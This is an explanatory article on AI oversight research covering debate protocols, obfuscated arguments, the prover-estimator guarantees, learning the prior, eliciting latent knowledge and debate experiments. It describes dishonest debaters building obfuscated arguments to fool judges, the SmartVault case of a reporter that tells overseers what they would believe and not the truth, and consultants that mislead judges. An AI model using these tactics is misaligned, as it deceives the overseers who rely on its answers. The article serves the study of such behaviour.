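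Obfuscated arguments can be hard to distinguish from honest ones. They are long, a single mistake can invalidate them, and they often differ from the reasoning that led the debater to a belief, but each of these is also true of many honest arguments. Even mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

One reader of the post suggested that the honest debater should start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but the debater's reasons for calling the argument obfuscated may be hard to defend. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that an approach will get messy without being able to prove it to a judge.

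### The debates on physics questions

The problem emerged in debates between people on short physics puzzles. The researchers had already addressed careless judging, after workers hired online gave poor verdicts, by keeping only judges who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly. Judges also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the puzzles would be hard for them.

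As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. Their examples concern an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early splits of these arguments, nobody could easily tell which half contained the mistake. The only obvious way to find it was to look at every claim.

The honest trees weren't much easier to judge. Two of them already had around 30 claims each when less than half of the tree was written out. The largest disagreement at any leaf was between about 100% and 96%. If a finished tree has 60 independent leaves and all must hold, a 96% chance for each leaf gives the conclusion only a 9% chance. Two debaters can therefore disagree sharply about the conclusion while almost agreeing about every leaf.

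The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater at a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Such a high threshold can arise under a logarithmic score. If the honest debater states 99.9% and the dishonest one 96%, the honest debater scores higher only if the judge puts the chance above 98.9%. A judge who is 97% sure, which would be enough for most purposes, rewards the dishonest debater.

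For longer arguments, even 99% confidence in each premise is far too low. If 1,000 independent premises each have a 99% chance of being true, ten of them will be false on average, and the chance that all are true is about one in 23,000. To be 90% sure of the whole argument, the judge would need to be about 99.99% sure of each premise. No one can expect a human judge to tell 99% from 99.99% after reading a few paragraphs about forces on an iceberg.

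Honest debaters also chose poor lines of argument. In a puzzle about three icebergs, the honest debater's tree had more than 20 claims and had reached a leaf in only one branch. The debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one of those claims, because they hadn't considered which Wikipedia passages could support it. They would have had to rewrite that part of the argument to cover all the forces on the iceberg.

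These debates show that people can produce obfuscated arguments in ordinary language, but not how often models would do so. The researchers hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They were also less sure that the tactic mattered in free-text debates, where a dishonest debater has easier options.

### Which arguments can still be trusted

Barnes and Christiano conclude that an argument can be trusted only if a random search would find a flaw if the conclusion were wrong. The argument may be small enough to search for a single mistake, or it may be robust, so that its conclusion is wrong only if many steps are wrong.

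A small number of random checks is enough for a robust argument of any length, as with the robust computations of Chen and colleagues. But if one false step in a million can make the conclusion false, the same number of checks will almost certainly miss that step.

Training can extend the search, because each debate checks a different leaf. If one leaf in 10,000 is false and Bob picks at random, he finds it about 100 times in a million debates, which may be enough for training to discourage Alice from making the false claim. With a billion leaves, he would probably never find it. Debate might therefore handle arguments too large for an unaided person to check, but only if they are small compared with the computation used in training.

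This greatly reduces what debate can guarantee in theory, because the results for PSPACE and NEXP assume debaters with unlimited computing power. If the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, Barnes and Christiano think one can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, for which one side can write out a full proof that a randomized program can check. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by arguments this small or robust.

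Amplification has the same weakness, even when everyone is honest. Suppose H asks copies of the model whether RSA-2048 has a factor in each of 1,000 ranges. The copies can't factor the number, so each gives the likelier answer, "no", and at least 998 of them are right. H combines the answers and wrongly concludes that the number is prime, and the developers train the model on that conclusion. A reply under the post by Barnes and Christiano describes the general problem as splitting a question into subquestions that include some the model can't answer. Without expanding the whole tree, one can't always distinguish such a split from one that leads to the right answer.

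Flagging doubtful leaves doesn't help much either. A model could correctly give each range about a 99.8% chance of being empty, so no leaf would stand out. Sending a few leaves to people would be pointless, because people can't factor the number.

### Questions with a planted answer

Bob can attack the factoring argument by showing that Alice can't answer the kind of question she has written. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that he choose two large primes, multiply them, and ask a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate whether the product has a factor in a certain range. Bob knows the answer because he knows the primes. If the copy gets it wrong, he has evidence that Alice is only guessing about the ranges in her argument.

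The method works only if Bob can write a question together with its answer, and if the copy can't tell this question from the ones that arise in the debate. Bob can't do this for some hard problems, such as finding an addition to a given text that makes a cryptographic hash function produce a required output. Even one matching text and addition are hard to find, so Bob has no solved puzzle to offer. If the task is instead to find any input that produces a given output, Bob can pick the input first and calculate the output.

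In the comments, a reader objected that the fresh copy could answer "I don't know". The judge would need a reason to think the planted question and the real ones are about equally hard before counting this against Alice. The respondent agreed, and added that nobody yet knew how to state the assumption in a useful form.

The reader also thought obfuscation might be possible only in special circumstances, since the chance of error has to be spread over many leaves. The reply was that weak forms are probably common. For example, if Alice has to find the best plan, she may know that more work would turn up a better one but not know what that plan is. Bob can often win such a debate if he gets more computing time than Alice. Factoring is much worse because there is almost no partial progress between knowing no factor and finding one.

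### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presents a protocol in which Bob doesn't have to find the mistake. In its example, a programmer submits one giant function. It is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer may not be able to point to any, and the programmer may not know where they are either. The reviewer can still estimate how likely each part is to work.

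Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. One debate works as follows:

1. Alice answers the root question, and Bob states the probability that the root claim is true. A program randomly draws a "yes" or "no" using Bob's probability. Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim.
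3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on each other. The program draws a yes or no for every sub-claim and applies the combination rule. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
4. Alice picks one sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until she reaches a leaf.
5. Alice says in which direction Bob is wrong about the leaf, and a person judges it. She gains or loses the difference between the human answer and Bob's probability.

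Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The possible reward grows at each stage by a factor of ρ, the highest sensitivity the rules are designed to handle, and reaches one point at the leaf. With d levels of splitting, the reward for matching the draw at the root is only 1/ρ^(d+1) of a point.

The table shows Alice's average reward in several debates with one level of splitting and ρ set to 2. With these settings, matching the draw at the root is worth 0.25 points, and the comparison in step 3 is worth up to 0.5. Alice says the conclusion is true in every case.

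| Argument | Bob's probability for the conclusion | Bob's probability for each sub-claim | Alice's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 11 studies must hold, and all do | 100% | 100% | 0.25 |
| The same | 0% | 100% | 0.5 |
| The same | 0% | 45% | 0.55 |
| All of 1,000 steps must hold, and one is false | 0% | 99.9% | 0 |
| All of 1,000 steps must hold, and all do | 0% | 99.9% | 0.001 |

The second and third rows show what happens if Bob lies about a true conclusion. If he tells the truth about the studies, his two sets of probabilities are inconsistent, and Alice wins points in step 3. To make them consistent, he has to claim that six of the eleven studies are wrong, without saying which. Each study then has a 45% chance of being right, so Alice can pick any one of them and win 0.55 points when a person confirms it. Bob loses more by lying than the 0.25 points he would lose by being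 honest.

The fourth row is an obfuscated argument. Bob knows that one of the 1,000 steps is false but not which one, so he gives each a 99.9% chance of being true. Alice has to pick a step where his probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, but she doesn't know which step is false either. If she says that 99.9% is too low for some step, she usually gains 0.001 points but loses 0.999 points once in 1,000 tries, so on average she gains nothing.

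### What the theorem guarantees

The July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves one guarantee for an honest Alice and another against a dishonest one. Under the first, called completeness, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points on average, however much computing power Bob has, provided that she can answer every sub-claim correctly and no split has a sensitivity above ρ.

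The guarantee against dishonesty, called soundness, doesn't require low sensitivity. Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. In the game in the table, an honest Alice earns at least 0.25 points on average. If she answers only 60% of the questions correctly, Bob can limit her to about 0.15. She therefore has a reason to become more honest, even if nobody finds the false steps in her arguments.

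Bob can do this because he needs only probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth. Suppose Alice could tell that false steps tend to be in the longest branches. Bob can use Alice's abilities, so he could find the same pattern and lower his probabilities for those branches. Once he has used every pattern that Alice can detect, she can only guess which way he is wrong.

The proof shows that such a Bob exists but gives no practical way to build him. Each correction to his probabilities requires knowing the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to find. Training would have to find a good enough Bob by other means, and an attempt with small language models failed.

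The bound on Bob's work also grows very quickly with the number of sub-claims in each split, because he needs a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims. Four sub-claims have 16 combinations, and ten have 1,024. Going from four to ten multiplies the bound by about 650,000. Each split therefore has to have few sub-claims, so a long argument needs more levels.

A reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is but Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes the two have similar abilities, as they would if both were copies of one model. If Alice is much stronger or works very differently, she may be able to exploit mistakes in Bob's probabilities that he can't detect. This is a drawback of using a different model as the critic, because the guarantee requires Bob to know what Alice knows, for example by reading her context or reasoning.

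Both guarantees concern rewards averaged over many debates, so the outcome of a single debate doesn't show who was right. The later protocol by Li and colleagues avoids this limitation.

### True arguments that the protocol rejects

The drawback is that the protocol also rejects some correct arguments, as the last row of the table shows. Alice has a correct argument with 1,000 steps and knows that each step is right. Bob claims that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. His probabilities are perfectly consistent, and the largest error that Alice can point to is 0.1%. She earns 0.001 points instead of at least 0.25, hardly more than in the row above, where the conclusion is false, so the protocol can't distinguish a true argument like this from a false one.

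The theorem's stability condition excludes such arguments. A split is ρ-stable if an error of at most ε in the probability of each sub-claim can change the probability of the claim above by at most ρ × ε. With 1,000 steps that must all hold, an error of 0.1% in each can change the conclusion from certainly true to certainly false, so ρ is 1,000. The smallest ρ for which a split is stable is its fractional block sensitivity, which also determines the number of human answers in the protocol by Li and colleagues.

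The problem remains when the steps are arranged in three levels of ten. An error of 0.1% at the leaves becomes 1% one level up, then 10%, then 100% at the root. Developers could accept this tree by setting ρ to 10, but the reward for honesty would fall to one ten-thousandth of a point, and detecting it in training would take a huge number of debates.

The main theorem in an earlier version contained a mistake that came from the definition of stability. That version limited the error in each sub-claim's conditional probability, meaning its probability given the answers to the sub-claims before it. The corrected version limits the error in each sub-claim's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake.

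The difference matters when doubts are linked. Suppose a conclusion needs most of eleven studies to be correct. All eleven are, but Bob gives each a 10% chance of being wrong. If his doubts are independent, the chance that at least six studies are wrong is only 0.03%, so the conclusion looks very safe. But Bob could instead claim an 18% chance that exactly six are wrong, without saying which six. Each study still has a 10% chance of being wrong, but the doubt about the conclusion is 600 times as large.

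The old definition didn't cover this strategy because it considered only cases where every conditional probability stayed close to the truth. Once the first few studies turn out to be wrong, Bob's probabilities for the others move far from the truth. Under the corrected definition, an argument that needs only a majority of its eleven correct studies to hold has a ρ of about 1.8, which is still far better than the 11 it would have if it needed all of them.

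The correction also affects one way of making an argument stable. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that a stable version of an argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports each human judgement. The stable version replaces each judgement with a majority vote over the pieces of evidence. But suppose each of the sixteen leaves in the tutoring tree rests on a majority of eleven pieces. Bob can claim that six pieces under one leaf are wrong, without saying which leaf or which six. The finding can then be certainly false even though each piece has only a 3.4% chance of being wrong, so the tree's sensitivity rises from 16 to 29.

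Under "all must hold", the finding itself therefore needs separate lines of support, such as several trials in different cities. Extra evidence at the leaves is not enough. *Avoiding Obfuscation* compares stability to the sensitivity checks in a meta-analysis, where researchers drop one study at a time and see how much the overall result changes.

Someone also has to establish that the lines of support are independent. If three trials used the same faulty reading test, they would count as three pieces of evidence, but the fault would undermine all of them. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether human judges can reliably recognise this kind of dependence.

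### How much the result settles

Beth Barnes commented on the protocol under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She was very impressed by the technical work and called the formalisation a big accomplishment. But she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions recursively. She found the paper's title "a bit misleading" and expected it to change, but the July 2026 version has the same title.

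Irving agreed with her assessment. The post claims only that the paper gives one way to get stable arguments, and leaves open whether most questions have them. It also stresses that safety doesn't depend on stability. A dishonest Alice gains nothing from an unstable argument, but an honest Alice can't use one either.

Jacob Pfau, one of the researchers behind the debate safety case, thought the result should matter more than Barnes allowed. He suggested that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments hadn't realised that the problem affects only completeness, the honest side's ability to win. Barnes answered that she had always seen it that way, since anyone who ignores every argument that might be obfuscated can avoid being fooled. She said the original problem was to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same, and she didn't think the new protocol solved the examples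 in her 2020 post.

Her point is strongest for the honest physics trees. They were long, and one mistake could invalidate them, so a protocol that rejects unstable arguments would probably have rejected them. Barnes read the 2025 definition as requiring the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error below it, which would exclude any proof that depends on every step. The corrected definition allows errors to grow from level to level, but the reward for honesty shrinks as the errors grow, which keeps long proofs of this kind impractical.

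Barnes saw two reasons for hope. First, the problem may be rare, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to build for most claims or because most of what models know has a short, stable argument. The honest debaters in her experiments may also have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Second, someone may find a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would know which branch contains a mistake. They would know this for a proof of a primality test, because they understand the mathematics well enough to check each lemma quickly, but not for a list of ranges that might contain a factor.

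Both sides wanted more experiments. Irving said studies since 2020 had mostly been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted experiments with well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question. Barnes also wanted them to test whether the judges reach the right answer very reliably, rather than whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

Pfau proposed a way to measure how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters read a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue about whether the proof uses a second theorem, before a judge who can't see it. A dishonest debater can present a different, correct proof, so checking the steps for mistakes isn't enough. The honest debater has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

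## Knowledge that cannot be written out as steps

An accountant who finds a mistake in a company's books has reasoned step by step, and can list the entries so that someone else can redo the sum. A radiologist who has read 50,000 chest scans may call a faint shadow almost certainly harmless without being able to give the patient a reason that the patient could check. She is generalising from data, namely the scans she has seen and what later happened to those patients.

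Argument trees suit knowledge like an accountant's, where each step depends on a few premises. People can trace a dispute about the total to one entry and check that entry without knowing the rest. A radiologist's judgement, however, depends on thousands of past cases taken together, each of which shows little on its own.

She can still be right to be 90% confident, if her past judgements of this kind were well calibrated. Giving the patient an argument he or she can check is much harder. Suppose she says the shadow has a soft edge. The patient can't tell a soft edge from a hard one, so the tree has to define softness and then explain why soft edges matter, which again comes from the thousands of scans. An expert can reason in fewer steps because she already has the concepts, but an argument for a layperson has to justify those concepts too.

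### Where the tree stops

Suppose a company trains a model on five million inspection records from steel pipelines. The model finds a pattern across hundreds of measurements that no engineer had noticed, and estimates that one section of pipe has a 90% chance of cracking within a year. The argument tree for this estimate might have four leaves.

| Leaf | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| The sensors on this section work | An engineer, by testing them |
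| Their readings match the pattern | A program |
| The records cover pipes like this one | An engineer who knows the steel and the site |
| The pattern is a reliable sign of cracking | Nobody, by looking at the pattern |

The pattern is a formula with hundreds of terms, and reading it doesn't show whether pipes that match it tend to crack. The model could split the last leaf into one claim for each record, but that would make five million claims. Flagging the leaf doesn't help either, because the engineers who receive it can only guess. Unlike an obfuscated argument, the tree may contain no mistake.

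The company could go through the records for every such question, which is slow. It could also ignore the prediction and lose what the model has learned, or accept the prediction unchecked.

### Learning the prior

The main proposal for addressing this gap is learning the prior, also known as imitative generalisation. It searches for a set of human-readable background beliefs that captures what can be learned from the data. People then use those beliefs to make predictions.

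Let x be a case, such as the measurements from one section of pipe, and y its outcome. D is the set of old records, and z is a text that states some background beliefs. People supply two judgements. Prior(z) is how plausible they find the beliefs before seeing the data, and P(y | x, z) is the chance they would give to outcome y in case x if they took z as true. The search looks for the text z* with the highest score:

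z* = the z that maximises log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), where the sum runs over all records (x, y) in D

The first term favours beliefs that people find plausible, and the second favours beliefs that lead them to predict the records well. People judge a sample of the records, one at a time, and models learn to imitate their judgements, so nobody has to read all the records.

A small example uses 20 old records. Nine of the ten sections near the sea cracked, as did one of the ten inland. By coincidence, all ten cracked sections carried a blue label, and no others did. The table uses natural logarithms, so a score closer to zero is better.

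| Beliefs | Prior | Log of prior | Fit to the records | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt causes cracks: 90% crack near the sea, 10% inland | 10% | −2.3 | −6.5 | −8.8 |
| Labels predict cracks: 95% crack with a blue label, 5% without | 0.001% | −11.5 | −1.0 | −12.5 |
| Nothing predicts cracks: half of all sections crack | 50% | −0.7 | −13.9 | −14.6 |

The labels fit the records best, so a network trained only on the records could easily rely on them. If a new pipeline had blue labels throughout, the network would then predict that nearly every section will crack. People find the explanation about salt far more plausible, and this outweighs its worse fit.

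With a larger set of about 34 records in the same proportions, the result would reverse and favor the labels. This would be correct if the blue label marked a bad batch of steel, but wrong if the coincidence had continued.

Once the search has found z*, people use it to predict outcomes for a random sample of the new cases, and a model learns to imitate their predictions for the rest. The model is therefore used only on cases like those it trained on, and generalizing from the old records to the new cases depends on human beliefs. According to *notes on learning the prior*, Paul Christiano argues for this approach because fitting a neural network to data in the usual way relies on the wrong prior (the wrong expectations before seeing the data), which he considers a safety problem. The method improves the average answer, but a model could still give a disastrous answer so rarely that training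 never catches it.

The greatest difficulty is that z may be too large to read. To predict as well as a neural network, z probably has to hold about as much information as the network's parameters. If describing an eight-billion-parameter model took one word per parameter, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 260 years of full-time work to read the description.

One response is to let people consult z through debate or amplification. Two models could argue about what z implies for a particular pipe, each quoting a few lines, and the judge would read only those lines. But this brings back the weaknesses of debate and amplification, including obfuscated arguments. If z is too long to write down, another model also has to produce passages of z on request.

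Another response is to make z a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. People could then use knowledge that is hard to put into words, such as what a soft edge looks like. However, a part described in the notes as detecting salt damage might respond to blue labels instead. This error wouldn't affect how well the network predicts the old records, so people would have to notice that the note doesn't match how the network works.

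People are also poor at giving probabilities to simple claims, let alone to a library of claims that depend on each other. They may do better at choosing the more plausible of two versions of z. Searching through long texts is likely to be much harder than training a network directly. Nobody has yet turned the proposal into a complete, practical algorithm.

### Making a model report what it represents

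Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) leaves the knowledge inside the model and tries to make the model report it honestly. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes a gap between the understanding a neural network can gain through gradient descent, the usual training method, and the understanding people could reach through scientific inquiry with similar computing power. If the gap is large, no readable z will predict as well as the network, and people have to get the knowledge from the network itself.

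In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI system protects a diamond, to explain the problem. A prediction model forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. The forecast for a sequence that replaces the diamond with a fake would look good too. To forecast that video correctly, the prediction model must in some way represent the fact that the diamond has gone. The aim is to get the model to answer "no" in this case when someone asks whether the diamond is still there.

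The obvious approach is to train a second output, called a reporter, to answer questions, using scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answers. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts what the prediction model represents into human terms, while the human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool people, and nobody can supply reliable training answers for those scenes. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator scores better in training because it copies the mistakes.

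Researchers have tried to find a reward that only the direct translator would earn. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers change more when the prediction model's internal state changes. But a reporter could earn this reward without answering honestly, by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video.

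*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a model to respond to evaluators of varying quality. After training, developers ask it to respond as if to an ideal evaluator. No ideal evaluator took part in the training, so the method depends on the model generalising beyond the evaluators it was trained with. That generalisation is hard to check for the same reason as in the SmartVault.

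For the pipeline, learning the prior would give engineers beliefs they could use to predict cracks themselves. ELK would let them ask the model what it predicts will happen inside the pipe, or whether it predicts normal readings only because a sensor has come loose, without needing to understand how it reached its answer. The model may still give an honest but wrong report that its pattern is reliable, so engineers would still need to test its calibration.

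### Experiments without human labels

Some recent experiments try to bring out what a model has learned without giving it any correct answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It looks for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together well, according to the model, and scores each set D of labelled claims with this formula:

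U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it gives those labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Without I(D), the search could get a high score by giving every claim the same label.

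The search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the most likely label according to the model, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. It also occasionally keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape a bad start.

The table shows how accurate Llama 3 models were after learning from different labels. The first column uses correct labels, except for the choice between replies, where it uses labels from individual human annotators.

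| Task | Correct or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Judge answers that reflect common misconceptions | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choose the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Tell which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

Labeling the blog posts is the closest match to the radiologist's trained eye. Human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, so the model had learned patterns they couldn't see, and ICM elicited those patterns without anyone describing them.

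Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored about the same as one trained with human labels, but it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

ICM failed when the required knowledge wasn't already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and ICM predicted this person's choices no better than chance. Anthropic, where many of the researchers worked, also says that ICM doesn't work with long inputs, because it has to fit many examples into one prompt. This would be a problem for leaves that need several pages of context.

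Simpler methods produce much of the same gain. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, measured the gap in performance between a model given no examples and one given many correctly labelled examples. Examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap, perhaps because they make the task clearer. Using the model's own predictions as examples, after removing contradictions, closed 83–100%.

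These results came from about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, training on correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another ten percentage points, while the label-free methods gained much less and sometimes fell to 50–55%. The larger set of correct labels probably taught the models something new, which the label-free methods can't do because they rely on what the models already know.

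Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. They used the published code, with settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed. On the task of choosing between replies, the labels reached about 75% accuracy and then fell to about 46% before the program had labelled all 256 examples. In real use, nobody would have the correct answers needed to stop the program at the right moment. The test on misconceptions wasn't fully label-free either, because the rule for contradictions used the correct answers to decide which claims had to share a label.

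*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It shows that favouring labels that fit together is equivalent to favouring labels with a short description under the pretrained model's prior. This approach is nearly the reverse of learning the prior, which uses what people find plausible to avoid relying on the network's expectations. As with argument networks, a consistent set of labels can still be wrong.

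*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of label-free methods in less favourable conditions, along with methods that train on easy questions in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones. It found no reliable method, though it didn't test ICM itself.

In one test, each mathematics problem had a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt stated that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points for most methods. Adding extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five points. In another test, the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly every method's labels matched the speaker's politics better than the facts. The methods seemed to find whichever feature was most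 salient to the model, whether or not it was the one the task called for.

The methods also had trouble when dangerous examples were rare. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, no label-free method scored above 0.75 at ranking safe commands above malicious ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.87 after training on easy questions, but one with eight billion scored only 0.67.

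The result that matters most for flagging came from mixing mathematics with statements of political opinion. The opinions have no agreed answer, so the methods should have scored them near the middle, but they were about as confident on the opinions as on the mathematics. A model that treats a value judgement as a settled fact won't flag it for people to review.

Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 models from 2024, so newer models may do better. But this kind of method is most useful when nobody has the correct answers, and in those cases it can fail without anyone noticing.

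### Testing a pattern without explaining it

The gap is narrower than the pipeline tree suggests, because a person doesn't have to understand a pattern to test it. The company can set aside some of its records before training and see how well the model predicts them. The leaf "the pattern is a reliable sign of cracking" then splits into claims that people and programs can check:

- The model never saw these records during training.
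- The company fixed the pattern before looking at the outcomes.
- Of 1,000 sections that matched the pattern, 900 cracked within a year.
- The section in question resembles those 1,000.

If the records are independent, the third claim implies that the true rate is between about 88% and 92%, with 95% confidence. The radiologist can support her judgement in the same way, with a record of how often similar judgements turned out to be right. Her patient then needs to trust only that record.

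The tree also has to include the number of patterns the model tried. If the model tests 200 useless patterns and keeps any with less than a 5% probability of doing so well by chance, it will keep about ten. The company should test the chosen pattern again on records that were not used to choose it.

This works best when the new case resembles the old ones. If the pipe uses a new alloy, a perfect result on 1,000 old pipes is much weaker evidence. Background beliefs from learning the prior could help here. If engineers know that the pattern detects salt damage, they can judge whether salt affects the new alloy the same way.

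Testing is also impossible if the outcome comes too late or nobody can observe it. A prediction that a pipe will last 50 years can't be fully tested for 50 years, although shorter predictions provide some evidence. In the SmartVault, the prediction model could forecast thousands of unseen videos perfectly while the diamond was missing, because the test only compares its forecasts with the camera's pictures. The pipeline records have the same weakness if inspectors look only at the outside of the pipe. A pattern that seems to predict sound pipes may then partly predict which cracks the inspectors will miss.

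## Testing the method on questions with known answers

No known experiment has tested all five steps of the cycle together. Most experiments test debate alone, on questions where the researchers know the right answer and the judge doesn't.

### Who knows what in a test

Developers would use the method on questions that people can't judge, which makes the results hard to check. Researchers usually avoid this problem with a design called sandwiching. They pick a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. People without the expertise then try to get reliable answers from the model, with no help from the experts, who grade the results at the end. Cotra proposed the design in 2021, using the example of people with no medical training trying to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or consulting the medical literature.

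Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simpler version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), with published answer keys instead of experts. Two groups of five people each answered 100 multiple-choice questions with help from a chat assistant. One group had specialised exam questions, and the other had questions about a story of about 5,000 words, which they had five minutes to read. With the assistant, people scored up to 36 percentage points higher than they did alone, but only about 10 points higher than the assistant did alone. Someone could have made most of the 36-point gain by copying the assistant's answers without checking them.

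A gain over the judge alone therefore proves little, and a good test needs several comparisons.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | What the judge already knows or can guess |
| Model alone | What the judge would score by copying the model |
| Judge with one adviser that argues for a randomly assigned answer | Protection against an adviser that is wrong half the time |
| Judge with one adviser that argues for its own answer | Protection against an adviser's honest mistakes |
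| Judge with all the information the model has | The best result one could expect |

The third comparison is consultancy, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced as a worst case of training on human approval, in which people can't tell true answers from false ones. It is easy to beat because a judge who believes everything the consultant argues will be right only half the time.

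An adviser that argues for its own answer, known as an open consultant, is harder for debate to beat. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested three groups of tasks on which the adviser's own answer was right 88%, 84% and 71% of the time. A judge who always agreed with it would have scored the same. On the first two groups, a debate after which the judge was right 80% of the time would beat ordinary consultancy by a wide margin but do worse than always agreeing with the open consultant.

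The conditions should also match in text length and number of model calls. A judge may do better after a debate simply because there is more to read. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which discussion between models improved reasoning no more than a majority vote over the same number of answers. For an argument tree, it is most important to match the number of human answers and the time they take.

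### Debates about hidden stories, 2023 and 2024

Michael and colleagues used difficult questions from QuALITY, the same set on which Guan and Hou later trained small models. Two debaters who had read a science-fiction story each argued for one of two possible answers to a question about it, and the judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they picked. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question with language models as the debaters.

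| Debaters and judges | Judge alone | One consultant | Debate | Judge with the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: people, human judges | about 50% (guessing) | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4, human judges | about 50% (guessing) | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4 Turbo, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
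| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4 Turbo, model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Debate didn't help in the second row, probably because GPT-4 was a poor liar and judges could usually spot its lies without an opponent's help. Human judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants fooled them 40% of the time.

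The 22-point gain in the last row has a different weakness. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers behind the 2023 study pointed out that the model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Since the consultant was wrong in half the cases, the judge could hardly do better than chance.

Khan and colleagues had each model write several versions of an argument and used the most persuasive one. Their most encouraging result was that the judge became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, whereas more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. This matters because training rewards debaters for winning. A later study described in the talk trained a Llama model to debate and again found that judges became more accurate as the debaters improved.

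The judges' confidence also helped show which verdicts were more likely to be right. When Khan and colleagues discarded human verdicts with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy on them was 94%. A team working with argument trees could send the questions below that threshold to more people. But in the human debates of 2023, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time. Such overconfidence would be a serious problem for a program that multiplies the judges' probabilities.

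In 52% of the mistaken verdicts after human consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of those after human debate, the honest debater had overlooked evidence that would have helped. In a third of the mistaken debates, the judge had stopped before the other side could answer. Michael and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble getting evidence out of dishonest consultants as models improve, and honest debaters to overlook less of it, though dishonest debaters would improve as well.

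### Tasks with nothing to hide

Hiding the story from the judge makes the debaters experts and the judge a non-expert only in a narrow sense, because the judge could do the task by reading the story. Debate may therefore help mainly by finding the right quotations, which is easier than helping a judge follow reasoning that would otherwise be too hard.

Kenton and colleagues tested this on nine sets of questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of different strengths judged in place of humans. Three sets came with a text that the judge couldn't see. The other six covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and the judge had the same information as the debaters.

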